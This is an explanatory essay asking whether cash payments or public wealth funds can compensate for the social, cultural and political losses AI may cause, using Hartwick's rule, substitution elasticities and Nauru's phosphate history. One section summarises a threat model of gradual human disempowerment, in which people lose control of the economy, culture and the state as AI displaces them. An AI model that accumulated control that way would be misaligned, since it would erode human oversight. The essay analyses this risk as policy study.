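# Can money make up for the social and cultural losses that AI may cause?

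## The losses in question and the offer of money

Advanced AI may come to do most of the work that people now do for pay. A common proposal is to tax the profits, or hand out shares in them, and send everyone a regular payment. The payment could replace people's wages, but it may not leave them as well off as before, because they also get things from working, from one another, from a common culture and from having a say in public decisions, and mostly they don't buy these things. Economists have spent about fifty years studying a similar problem, which is whether machines, schools and savings can make up for the forests, fish and minerals that a society uses up. Their answers and disagreements offer a way to ask which of the losses from AI a payment could cover.

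### The offer

The simplest version is universal basic income, which Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026) describes as a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, whatever their job or wealth. The AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both treat it as a measure for the worst case. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggests funding it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. An Anthropic company page with the same title ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. It recommends training grants and wage insurance at about 5%, prioritises larger unemployment benefits at 10%, and discusses basic income only for unemployment above any level on record.

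Beside President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, Elon Musk predicted an "age of abundance" that would bring a universal high income, not just a basic one, as Stanciuc reported in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (2026). When Musk also promised everyone better medical care, a reporter called back that this would not hold for people without a job, and Musk answered that jobs have always changed. He had been more specific about the mechanism in April, when he wrote on X that cheques from the federal government were the best way to handle unemployment caused by AI, as Colliander reported in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (2026).

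Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved from favouring cash payments to favouring shared ownership. In an interview on 30 April he said his belief in basic income had weakened and fixed payments would not be enough, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Earlier that month OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth, along with higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory. By July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times story that Moon (2026) relays in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In October Anthropic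 pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*.

A legislature sets the size of the cheque, while the value of the share rises and falls with the companies' fortunes. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security*, Mureithi (2026) also asks whether the money is there to compensate people whose jobs AI takes or to let everyone benefit from the wealth AI creates. The same article reports that the head of Germany's employment agency thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs in 15 years and that a similar number of new ones may appear. This is far from the end of paid work, and a universal high income is meant for a much larger change than the one German officials are planning for.

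The people making these offers have a stake in how the public responds. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could buy acceptance for AI while ownership stays concentrated. Still, some of them acknowledge that money is not enough. Amodei writes that people will need meaning, purpose and agency as well as economic provision, calls that need "ultimately more important", and doubts that policy can address it directly. Anthropic describes financial support as necessary but insufficient, and adds that "there is dignity in work." Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a payment covers every loss, but the proposals lack an account of which losses it covers and how much money that would take.

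### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other losses most fully. In its scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in one role after another. Firms and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold out fall behind, so this can happen without any AI system seizing power or conspiring with others. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper argues that this loss could be permanent and could end in human extinction.

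The argument starts by asking why large institutions serve people at all, a question that rarely comes up. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking, boycotting companies, campaigning, and teaching their children some values rather than others. The second is that institutions depend on people. An economy that runs on human labour has to pay people, who then spend the money on what they want. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive, and it needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to survive, which has limited how much damage ideologies could do to the communities that held them.

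Dependence is easy to overlook because, as the paper points out, nobody has seen a society without it. The two reasons also overlap more than they seem to. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the right to strike may survive in law but have little effect. Something similar could happen to voting. The paper compares this to "rentier states", governments funded by oil or other outside revenue that have less need to listen to their citizens.

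How bad this gets depends on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and people live on capital, redistribution or a basic income. Public services may improve and crime may fall. Elections continue, though politicians rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effect to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are still marginal in the states around them.

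Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer meet even their basic needs or keep basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable in an economy that looks wealthy by standard measures. The state might come to treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

For the question of compensation, relative disempowerment is the hard case. If people cannot buy food, then the payment has failed to arrive or has failed to buy enough, and no one would say that money had made up for anything. In the relative case the money does arrive. Basic income is in fact one of the things that Kulveit and colleagues list as keeping people comfortable while their influence drains away, so the offer of money is already part of the scenario. They still count the outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity would no longer direct its resources to ends of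 its own choosing. A reader may disagree. Plenty of people would give up a small share of influence over the world economy for a large rise in income, and the paper itself concedes that its milder cultural scenario is "not obviously bad". (Whether people without influence could keep the payment coming is a further problem, which belongs with the discussion of political power.)

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats society as passively shaped by technology. Its feedback loops all make things worse, whereas real societies also push back, and Jedlička would expect mobilisation and open conflict long before people quietly became irrelevant. This seems right as a criticism of the forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, mainly to explain why it might fail. The objection matters less to the question about money, which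 would arise even if only part of the scenario happened. If AI took over half of a country's office work and much of its public administration, and then stopped, there would already be people with adequate incomes who had suffered social or cultural losses.

### What people stand to lose

Kulveit and colleagues organise their argument by institution. To ask about compensation it helps to sort the losses by what a person would miss. The things in question are social and cultural goods, meaning things of value that people make and enjoy together and mostly do not buy. They fall into four groups:

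- **What work gives beyond pay.** A job fills the day, supplies company, and gives a person a skill to be good at and other people who rely on it.
- **Personal ties.** These include friendship, marriage, care within families and ordinary neighbourliness. AI companions could take over roles that friends, partners and therapists now fill. For someone lonely that may be a gain, since the affection and patience on offer are things many people cannot get from others.
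- **Shared knowledge, skills and culture.** A living language belongs here, as do a craft and a musical tradition. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this kind of good could erode in advance: once people expect AI to do a task, they have less reason to learn it, and the skill thins out before the machine has fully arrived.
- **Political influence.** This covers the vote, and also the leverage that citizens have because the state needs their taxes, their labour and their cooperation.

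The groups overlap. A nurse who loses her job may also lose colleagues who were her friends, skills that the ward's staff maintained together, and a union that had some influence in local politics. Sorting the losses matters because a payment may compensate well for one kind and badly for another. Money can buy a retired engineer a workshop and the time to use it. It is less clear what it would buy for the last few speakers of a language, who need more people to speak it with.

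### What counts as compensation

Economists use the word more strictly than most people do. Compensation is the payment that brings a person back to the level of welfare she had before the loss, as she herself judges it. Write *u*(*y*, *g*) for her welfare when she has income *y* and an amount *g* of the goods she does not buy. She starts with *y*₀ and *g*₀ and ends up with *y*₁ and *g*₁. The compensation is the sum *C* that solves

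*u*(*y*₁ + *C*, *g*₁) = *u*(*y*₀, *g*₀).

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year until AI takes over her job. A payment of $50,000 a year would restore her income. But if she also liked her colleagues and liked being good at something, she might need $70,000 a year to feel as well off without them. Then *C* is $70,000, and a payment of $50,000 leaves her worse off even though her income is the same. A high income instead of a basic one might be enough. But for some losses the equation may have no solution, because no sum would bring the person back to where she was.

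Trials of cash payments offer limited evidence on this question. Mureithi summarises a study by the research group OpenResearch in which about 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked roughly 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and more than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year. Participants received the money on top of the lives they already had, in a country where most adults still worked, so the study doesn't show whether money can make up for the loss of a job, or of a whole town's jobs.

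Compensation can also be hypothetical. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made food cheaper but reduced landlords' rents. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

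Suppose AI brings its owners $3 trillion a year and does harm to everyone else that $2 trillion a year would make up for. The owners could compensate everyone else and still have $1 trillion left, so the change passes the test even if they pay nothing. If they do pay the $2 trillion, nobody ends up worse off than before. Forecasts that AI will make society richer "overall" usually support only the claim that the winners could compensate the losers. The payments that Musk, Altman and Amodei have in mind are attempts to actually compensate them.

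They are rough attempts, because their size is based on the gains rather than the losses. The value of five per cent of a company's shares depends on what the company is worth, which has no relation to what the bookkeeper gave up. It could be far too little for her, or more than she needs. The wage insurance that Amodei and Anthropic favour for milder disruption does start from the loss, since it tops up the income of someone who has to take a worse-paid job, but it covers only lost pay.

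Another weakness of the Kaldor-Hicks test is that it assumes every loss has a finite price. This matters more here than in the case of grain, where landlords lost rent, which is already money. If no sum could make up for what some of the people harmed by AI have lost, the winners could not compensate them even in theory, and faster growth would not change that. Whether the winners could compensate them therefore depends on how well money, and what it buys, can replace the four groups of goods.

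### Two positions on substitution

Environmental economists call one of the main answers weak sustainability, the view that a society may run down one kind of wealth if it builds up enough of another. Suppose a family sells the orchard it inherited and spends the proceeds on training two children as electricians. If their wages more than make up for the lost apples, then on this view the family has lost nothing that counts. The view is called "weak" because it demands little. Robert Solow and others worked out the theory for oil and minerals in the 1970s, and Hartwick's rule turned it into practical advice that a country should reinvest what it earns from an exhaustible resource. Someone who takes this view of AI would say that a large enough payment could make up for people's lower standing at work and weaker influence over government, because they would have better housing, better medicine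 and much more free time.

Strong sustainability is the view that some kinds of wealth must be maintained in their own right because nothing can replace them. Economists call the parts of the environment that fit this description critical natural capital, and the ozone layer is a standard example. A moderate form of the view allows plenty of trading, but only above a floor. Sleep is similar. Someone who cuts back from eight hours to seven and a half to earn overtime may be better off, but at three hours a night no pay rise helps, because she is too tired to enjoy anything she buys with it. Applied to AI, the moderate view would mean that money can make up for some loss of friendship, skill or political influence, but that past a certain point no payment is large enough.

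A person can hold the weak view about one good and the strong view about another. Office routine may be like the orchard, and a vote that counts may be more like sleep.

Both positions were originally about forests, fisheries and mines, and no published work seems to have applied the whole framework to AI. It fits imperfectly in at least one respect, since using a mine depletes it, whereas languages, crafts and the habit of voting decline when people stop practising them.

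## Reinvesting the gains: how Hartwick's rule works and what it needs

A country that lives off its oil can spend the money as it comes in, or invest it in things that will still produce something when the wells are dry. Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, found that a country could reinvest well enough that no later generation would consume less than the first, if machines can substitute for enough of the oil. Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, stated the exact savings rule, which is that the country puts all the income from the resource into machines, buildings and other produced capital, and lives on the rest of its output.

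The optimistic case for AI applies weak sustainability to social losses. For oil, economists have worked out exactly when that view is correct.

### The derivation

Let *F*(*K*, *R*) be what the country produces in a year with an amount *K* of capital and a yearly use *R* of oil. Population and technology stay fixed, machines don't wear out, and pumping the oil costs nothing. The country consumes *C* and invests the remainder, so its capital grows by

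*K̇* = *F*(*K*, *R*) − *C*,

where the dot means change per year. Write *P* for the price of oil, which in a competitive market equals the extra output from one more barrel (∂*F*/∂*R*). Write *r* for the return on capital, the extra output from one more unit of it (∂*F*/∂*K*). Income from oil is then *PR*, and Hartwick's rule is

*K̇* = *PR*.

Consumption is therefore *C* = *F*(*K*, *R*) − *PR*, and each year it changes by

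*Ċ* = (*rK̇* + *PṘ*) − (*PṘ* + *ṖR*) = *rK̇* − *ṖR*.

The first bracket is the change in output, and the second is the change in the oil income that the country has to invest. Pumping one barrel less lowers both output and required investment by *P*, so the *PṘ* terms cancel.

The last step uses Hotelling's rule, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931. Oil in the ground earns its owner nothing except the rise in its price, while money in machines earns *r*. If the oil price rose more slowly than that, owners would pump faster and buy machines with the proceeds. If it rose faster, they would leave the oil where it was. They are content to do some of each only when the price rises at the rate *r*, so that *Ṗ* = *rP*. Putting both rules into the last equation gives

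*Ċ* = *r*·*PR* − *rP*·*R* = 0.

Suppose a country pumps 10 million barrels of oil a year at $100 each and earns 5% on capital. It invests the $1 billion from the oil, which raises yearly output by $50 million. Meanwhile, the oil price rises by $5, which adds $50 million to what the country must invest. The extra output covers the extra investment, so consumption stays the same.

### Whether it can last

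The proof shows that consumption stays level for as long as the country follows both rules, but not that the country can follow them forever. That depends on how well capital can replace oil.

The usual textbook case is the Cobb-Douglas formula, *F* = *K*ᵃ*R*ᵇ, in which 1% more capital raises output by *a*% and 1% more oil raises it by *b*%. Consumption can then stay constant forever only if *a* is larger than *b*, because oil use must fall fast enough for the reserve to last. Under the rule, the country invests the same amount every year, so its capital grows steadily, and the oil it needs to keep output level is proportional to *K* to the power −*a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, doubling the capital cuts the yearly need for oil to an eighth, and the total needed over all future years is finite. If *a* and *b* are equal, doubling the capital only halves the need. Yearly use then shrinks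 roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so any reserve eventually runs out.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is exactly 1. If it is below 1, a barrel of oil can yield only a limited amount of output, however many machines the country owns. A finite stock of oil then yields a finite total output, so no positive level of consumption can last forever without technical progress.

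In *Extraction path and sustainability*, Bazhanov (2021) worked through an example with fairly realistic figures. A country of 100 million people starts with 75 tonnes of oil per head in the ground and $70,000 of capital per head, and at first uses 3 tonnes of oil per head a year. In each of the three cases below, the country obeys both Hartwick's rule and Hotelling's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly consumption per head | Outcome |
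| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $2,330 | Collapse after 31 years |
| 1.0 | $5,663 | Oil runs out after 39 years |
| 1.1 | $5,586 | Lasts for ever, with oil left over |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the country invests 67% of its output at the start and 71% by the end. Its capital per head more than triples, but the oil needed to run it is then gone. Its people would have done better to use up their capital along with the oil, which would have supported them for almost 60 years while consumption rose to about $7,000. So when substitution is poor, the rule can be bad advice. The middle case meets the condition on the exponents (0.3 for capital against 0.2 for oil) but still fails because the country pumps oil too fast at the start. Bazhanov adds that the long-run elasticity is hard to estimate, so a real government might not know which of the three cases it was in.

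### Technical progress

All of this assumes that technology does not change. Asheim and Buchholz (2000) state in *The Hartwick Rule* that the rule does not apply without that assumption. If each barrel does 2% more work every year, a country can keep its output constant while using about 2% less oil every year. A reserve worth fifty years of current use then never runs out, even if machines cannot replace oil at all. In a second 1977 paper, *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents*, Hartwick showed that the savings rule can also keep consumption per head constant as the population grows, if capital becomes more productive at the same rate.

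This is the best argument for optimism about growth driven by AI. A society that gets more out of scarce things each year can lose some of them and still live better than before. If AI speeds up research in every field, society may need to save far less than Hartwick's rule requires.

The progress has to be of the right sort. When the elasticity is below 1, the limit on what a barrel can yield rises only with progress that makes the oil itself go further, not with better machines. The same would hold for social goods that money replaces badly (the next section discusses how badly). Cheaper cars and better medicines would not help people get more from a shrinking circle of friends. Some uses of AI might make social goods go further. For example, translation software could let two thousand speakers of a language publish and read far more in it than before, so that the same number of speakers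 would support a richer culture. But forecasts of rapid economic growth are mostly about goods like cars and medicines.

Applying the rule also requires deciding how to count progress. *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen, 2002), an expanded version of the earlier paper, treats knowledge as a kind of capital and research as investment in it when progress comes from research. When progress happens regardless of what anyone does, the paper treats the passing of time as a stock too, with its own price. Setting that price requires a forecast of future progress. A person who is confident about AI can forecast so much progress that they conclude society is free to run down almost anything else. Bazhanov advises against relying on such hopes in studies of sustainability, because if the progress never comes, a country that counted on it will already have used up what it needed.

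### Obeying the rule for a while

Hartwick thought that investing all the returns from exhaustible resources would in itself be fair to later generations. Asheim and Buchholz argued that this reads too much into the result. A government that overestimates the size of its oilfield can consume too much even while it invests all its oil income and the price rises at Hotelling's rate, and get no warning until the field is empty. Today's prices depend on what people expect later. If everyone overestimates the reserve, they price each barrel too low, and investing all the oil income is not enough to make up for the oil they use.

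Hartwick's rule can mislead a government even when its estimates are right. Asheim and colleagues construct an economy with perfect foresight that follows the rule for some years, then consumes too much and runs out of both capital and oil. In another example, a country's net investment is negative for a time even though its consumption is low enough to sustain forever. They explain that in an efficient economy, the value of net investment today equals the present value of all future changes in welfare. Zero net investment therefore means only that future rises and falls in welfare cancel out in present value. They conclude that the rule describes a path of constant welfare but has "little prescriptive value" for a government trying to reach one.

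Asheim and colleagues also show that the rule can hold even when machines cannot replace nature at all. People usually assume it can't, which would make the rule useless to anyone who believes in strong sustainability. In one example, production needs machines and raw material in fixed proportions, and the material comes from a stock that regrows. A country follows the rule by keeping both stocks steady. Asheim and Buchholz borrow an analogy from the economist Richard Norgaard. A society that lives off a forest does more for its descendants by letting trees grow than by piling up saws. In that situation another saw is worth next to nothing, so buying saws would not count as much of an investment.

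A market left to itself won't follow the rule either. Pezzey (2001), in *Optimality, Hartwick's Rule, and Instruments of Sustainability Policy and Environmental Policy*, points out that people who care less about the future than about the present will generally choose a path on which consumption does not stay constant. To change that, the government in Pezzey's model taxes consumption at a rate that eventually falls below zero and becomes a subsidy, which encourages people to postpone consumption. He criticises writers who suggest that fairness between generations requires only correct accounting, when it also requires somebody to consume less now.

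### From oil to trust

The rule extends to any number of stocks, as Dixit, Hammond and Hoel showed in 1980. Each stock needs a shadow price, which is what one more unit of it is worth to present and future welfare, whether or not anyone trades it. Wealth in this broad sense does not fall if

*p*₁*Ṡ*₁ + *p*₂*Ṡ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*Ṡ*ₙ ≥ 0,

where *Ṡ*₁ is the yearly change in the first stock, *p*₁ is its shadow price, and so on through the list. Hartwick (1978), in *Investing returns from depleting renewable resource stocks and intergenerational equity*, had already covered stocks that regrow, for which only the net loss matters. If loggers take 100 trees while 80 grow, the country has 20 trees to make up for.

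To apply the condition to AI, let *K* be produced capital, which now includes data centres and AI systems, and let *T* be the level of trust in a country. Wealth does not fall if *p*ₖ*K̇* + *p*ₜ*Ṫ* ≥ 0. If capital grows by $900 billion in a year and the loss of trust is worth $400 billion, the country's wealth has risen by $500 billion. These numbers are hard to find, and it is hard to get anyone to act on them.

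An oil company that pumps too fast gives up money it could have made later, so it has a reason to hold back. Nobody owns the trust between neighbours or citizens' influence over the state. When an insurer replaces its claims department with AI, it saves the wages and pays nothing for the friendships that end or the union branch that closes. No price rises as trust grows scarce, and there is no income *PR* to reinvest. Asheim and colleagues acknowledge that prices for stocks such as knowledge and environmental resources are hard to find, but they assume that these prices can be found because the theory requires them.

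Pezzey looks at what changes when people value a stock for its own sake, as they do a landscape. Keeping such a stock brings a benefit every year on top of any rise in its price, so society should use it up more slowly than Hotelling's rule implies. But each person enjoys only a small part of the benefit and ignores the rest, so Pezzey recommends a subsidy for holding the stock. A rough social equivalent would be a grant that keeps a village school open after it becomes cheaper to teach the children at home with AI.

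The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Asheim and colleagues state that they leave out distribution within a generation. The total would still be positive if the $900 billion went to shareholders in a few cities while trust declined in towns where people own no shares. As with the Kaldor-Hicks test, the gainers could compensate the losers but might not. A public wealth fund like the one OpenAI has proposed would spread some of the gain. It is closer to Hartwick's idea than a monthly cheque because the fund keeps its capital and can go on paying if tax revenue falls, whereas people mostly spend a cheque.

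Prices also cause trouble because social stocks can recover from some losses and collapse after others. A language with 50,000 speakers may lose 1,000 of them and regain them in a generation. When only 2,000 are left, the shops and the school may already have switched to another language, and parents stop using the old one at home because their children have little use for it. Losing one more speaker then does far more harm than it did at 50,000. The formula is accurate for small changes at current shadow prices, but someone who keeps using the earlier price will calculate that the country is growing richer even as the language dies out.

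Even in calmer conditions, the shadow price of trust is a guess. Suppose capital grows by $900 billion while a survey measure of trust falls by three points. The country has gained if each point is worth $200 billion, but it has lost if each is worth $400 billion. An oil company that misjudges the value of its oil soon finds out from what customers will pay. Trust isn't bought and sold, so a government that prefers the lower figure can keep using it for years.

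### Nauru

Nauru is a coral island of 21 square kilometres in the Pacific that once consisted largely of high-grade phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. *The physical destruction of Nauru* (Gowdy and McDaniel, 1999) presented the island as an example of weak sustainability. According to the book *Paradise for Sale* (McDaniel and Gowdy, 2000), Australia, Britain and New Zealand took about 34 million tons of phosphate while they governed the island as trustees. The islanders received 2% of the revenue in 1948 and 22% in 1966.

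Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the phosphate mine. In *From Riches to Rags*, Helen Hughes estimates that it had exported 43 million tonnes by 2001, for about A$3.6 billion in 2000 prices. Hughes, an economist who had helped the islanders negotiate a better price in 1963, writes that they knew the phosphate would run out and meant to invest as Kuwait did. In 1975 their income per head was the second highest in the world, after Saudi Arabia's.

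The islanders did save. McDaniel and Gowdy list investments in an airline, a shipping line, an office tower in Melbourne, hotels and offices from Honolulu to Washington, a brewery in the Solomon Islands and a London musical, which lost US$2 million. Swindlers took at least US$12 million more. By the mid-1980s the trust funds held just over A$1 billion, but the government owed more than A$600 million. Howes and Surandiran (2021) report in *Nauru* that the main fund then shrank from A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$0.3 billion in 2004. In 2004 a lender began seizing the island's mortgaged buildings over an unpaid loan of $236 million. Hughes thought the islanders' common assets, after debts, were worth A$30 million at most.

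Hartwick's rule would have required the island to invest everything left from its sales after production costs. Hughes puts those costs at 30% of sales, which leaves about A$2.5 billion. At the 7% return she assumes, a fund of that size would pay about A$175 million a year, or A$16,000 for each of the 11,000 inhabitants. That return is generous if it has to be earned after inflation, but half of it would still bring in A$8,000 each. In Hughes's own calculation, the island invests only half its sales revenue but reinvests the returns, and ends up with more than A$8 billion.

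Nauru did not follow the rule on the financial side, so its bankruptcy is not evidence that the rule fails. Howes and Surandiran find that most of the boom income went on consumption and high public wages, and that the investments were often unsound. Nauru's case is still a warning for anyone planning a fund from AI profits, because the Nauruans knew what they had to do and had the money to do it. Hughes blamed the communal trusts, whose money officials could waste because no individual owned a share, and wanted to divide what was left among families.

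Nauru later became a high-income country again, but its phosphate savings contributed little to this. By 2019–20 an Australian centre for asylum seekers supplied 58% of government revenue, and fees from foreign tuna boats had roughly tripled in six years. Howes and Surandiran note that the government spent most of the money from this second boom as well. It did start the Nauru Intergenerational Trust Fund, which it runs jointly with donor countries to guard against mismanagement. The fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives net assets of A$351 million. According to the IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025), the fund is on track for its 2033 target, though the government still needs to spend more carefully.

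Even a well-run fund would have left some of Nauru's losses uncovered. Mining turned about 80% of the island into ruins, according to the University of California Press, the book's publisher. McDaniel and Gowdy expect the mined plateau to need more than a thousand years to recover much of its plant and animal life naturally. Australia agreed in 1993 to pay A$107 million towards restoring the land mined before independence. The islanders have also lost the skills they would need to live without imports, and Hughes reports that 40% of them have diabetes. If Nauru had counted land, skills and health as stocks with shadow prices, it would have had to invest more than A$2.5 billion, and it is unclear what it could have bought to make up for some of these losses.

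Nauru's losses came from the Second World War as well as from phosphate mining. Japan deported 1,200 Nauruans, about two thirds of the native population, and at least a third of those deported died. Not all the changes that followed mining were losses. The old economy of fish, coconuts and pandanus fruit supported about 1,300 people in 1886, far fewer than live there now. Gowdy arrived one Christmas Eve expecting to find people in despair over their ruined island, and was surprised at how happy they were.

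## How much money replaces a lost good: the arithmetic of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution for welfare as well as for production. In welfare, it measures how well the things people buy can replace the things they have lost. With a formula for welfare and an estimate of the elasticity, economists can calculate how large a payment would have to be to make up for the loss, and whether any payment would be enough.

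### The formula

Write *c* for what a person buys in a year and *s* for how much she has of some social good, such as time with friends. The standard formula for her welfare *u* is

*u*ᵐ = (1 − *w*)·*c*ᵐ + *w*·*s*ᵐ, with *m* = 1 − 1/σ.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) use this formula for bought goods and nature in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*. This section extends it to friendship, which they do not. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the social good matters to her relative to what she buys. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), and *m* is only shorthand. If she could buy the social good too, and its price rose by 1% relative to other prices, she would reduce her ratio of *s* to *c* by about σ%. A high elasticity therefore means that she switches readily between the two.

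When σ is very large, *m* is close to 1 and her welfare is a weighted sum of *c* and *s*. Each lost unit of *s* costs the same to replace, however much she has already lost. When σ is close to 0, her welfare depends only on the scarcer good, as with left and right shoes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *u* = *c*¹⁻ʷ*s*ʷ, the Cobb-Douglas form again.

### A worked example

If we measure the goods in units such that she starts with 1 of each, and weight them equally (*w* = 0.5), her initial welfare is 1. The table shows how much she must consume to get back to 1 after losing part of the social good.

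| Social good left | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | No finite amount |

At an elasticity of 0.5, *m* is −1 and the formula becomes 1/*u* = 0.5/*c* + 0.5/*s*. If *s* falls to 0.6, then 0.5/*s* rises to 0.83. To keep *u* at 1, 0.5/*c* must fall to 0.17, so *c* must rise to 3. If *s* falls to 0.5, then 0.5/*s* is 1. Extra consumption makes 0.5/*c* smaller but never zero, so her welfare approaches its old level without reaching it. If *s* falls further, her welfare levels off below its old level, however much she consumes.

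Someone who spends $50,000 a year would need an extra $11,000 to $17,000 to make up for losing a fifth of the social good, depending on which of the table's elasticities is right. To make up for losing two fifths, they would need an extra $25,000 if the elasticity is 2, but $100,000 if it is 0.5.

This makes it hard to learn the elasticity from small losses. The bookkeeper needs $70,000 to feel as well off as she did on $50,000. With equal weights, she could have lost a third of a good whose elasticity is 2, or 22% of a good whose elasticity is 0.5. If she then lost the same amount again, she would need about $101,000 with an elasticity of 2 and $250,000 with an elasticity of 0.5.

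The social good's weight also matters. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 but the weight falls to 0.1, losing half of the social good requires a *c* of only 1.125, where before no amount was enough. Compensation then becomes impossible only when *s* falls to 0.1. For any elasticity below 1, it becomes impossible when *s* falls to *w* raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.9 with equal weights, she would have to lose 99.8% of the social good to reach that point. If the elasticity is above 1, enough consumption can make up for even a total loss. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, she would need four times her original consumption.

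Money fails to make up for damage to a craft tradition, for example, only if bought goods are poor substitutes for it, the tradition matters a good deal to the people concerned, and they lose a large part of it.

### What growth does to the exchange rate

As people grow richer, they will give up more bought consumption for one more unit of the social good. That exchange rate is proportional to *c*/*s* raised to the power 1/σ, so each year it rises by about

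(growth of *c* − growth of *s*) / σ.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while the social good shrinks by 1%. The gap is 11 percentage points, so the relative value of the social good rises by 22% a year at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 5.5% at an elasticity of 2. A town that compensates residents whenever a community hall closes would have to double the payment roughly every three years at the lower elasticity and every thirteen at the higher.

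Most of this increase happens because an extra dollar means less to people who already have many, so it does not show that they are worse off. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, welfare climbs for about 21 years and peaks 46% above where it started. After that, the decline of the social good outweighs the growth in consumption. Welfare is back at its starting level after 69 years, even though people consume about 700 times as much, and it keeps falling. At an elasticity of 2, welfare never stops rising, but both societies would look successful for the first twenty years.

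### A minimum that people will not trade away

At an elasticity of 1 or more, the formula implies that a person would accept some payment for giving up nearly all of the social good. That seems wrong for anything people need. Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas (2015), in *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption*, deal with this by adding a subsistence level *f*, and above it only the surplus counts:

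*u*ᵐ = (1 − *w*)·*c*ᵐ + *w*·(*s* − *f*)ᵐ.

Below *f*, a person cares only about getting more of the scarce good and will not consider any trade. The paper is about nature, and its obvious cases are food, water and air, but the definition can also include immaterial needs.

Suppose that *f* is 0.4, the weights are equal and σ is 1. When *s* falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the consumption she needs rises to 1.5, 3 and 6. Without a minimum, it would rise only to 1.25, 1.67 and 2. At 0.4 no payment is enough. If σ is 2, the required consumption rises only to about 3.15 as *s* approaches 0.4, where compensation abruptly becomes impossible. A government that raised its payments gradually could not tell from their size that it was close to this limit.

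If people need a minimum amount of a good, the true elasticity is lower than σ and depends on how much of the good is left. Baumgärtner and colleagues give the example of water, which people readily trade for other things when it is plentiful but not when it is scarce. In *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, Drupp (2016) simulated how quickly nature as a whole might become harder to substitute. He assumed that people need 15% of what nature now provides, that nature's services shrink by 0.52% a year and that consumption grows by 1.88% a year. The elasticity starts at 2 and drops below 1 after 255 years, or after 201 years if people need 20%.

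The relative value of the good also rises faster near the minimum. If *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.4, a 1% fall in *s* removes 5% of the surplus, so it raises the relative value five times as much as it would without a minimum. This minimum reflects what people are willing to trade, and it may differ from the size below which a language or a fishery collapses.

### What studies of nature have found

Most estimates for nature are indirect. Researchers ask people the most they would pay for something such as cleaner water, then compare the answers of richer and poorer groups. If everyone has the same water and the formula is right, a 1% higher income raises the amount people would pay by 1/σ%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Drupp, Turk and colleagues collected 735 pairs of average incomes and average payments from 396 studies in 74 countries. People offered about 0.59% more for each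 1% of extra income, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22. Nature's services were shrinking by about 1% a year while income per head grew by 1.8%, so the relative value of those services was rising by about 1.7% a year.

The implied elasticity varies widely around the average, from about 2.3 for water purification to 1.15 for the spiritual and religious value of nature. In the quarter of samples with the highest incomes, it is only about 0.5. If that is accurate, a population that AI had made rich might find nature harder to replace than people do on average today. But the 0.5 estimate is imprecise, and the elasticity is nearly the same in samples above and below the median income.

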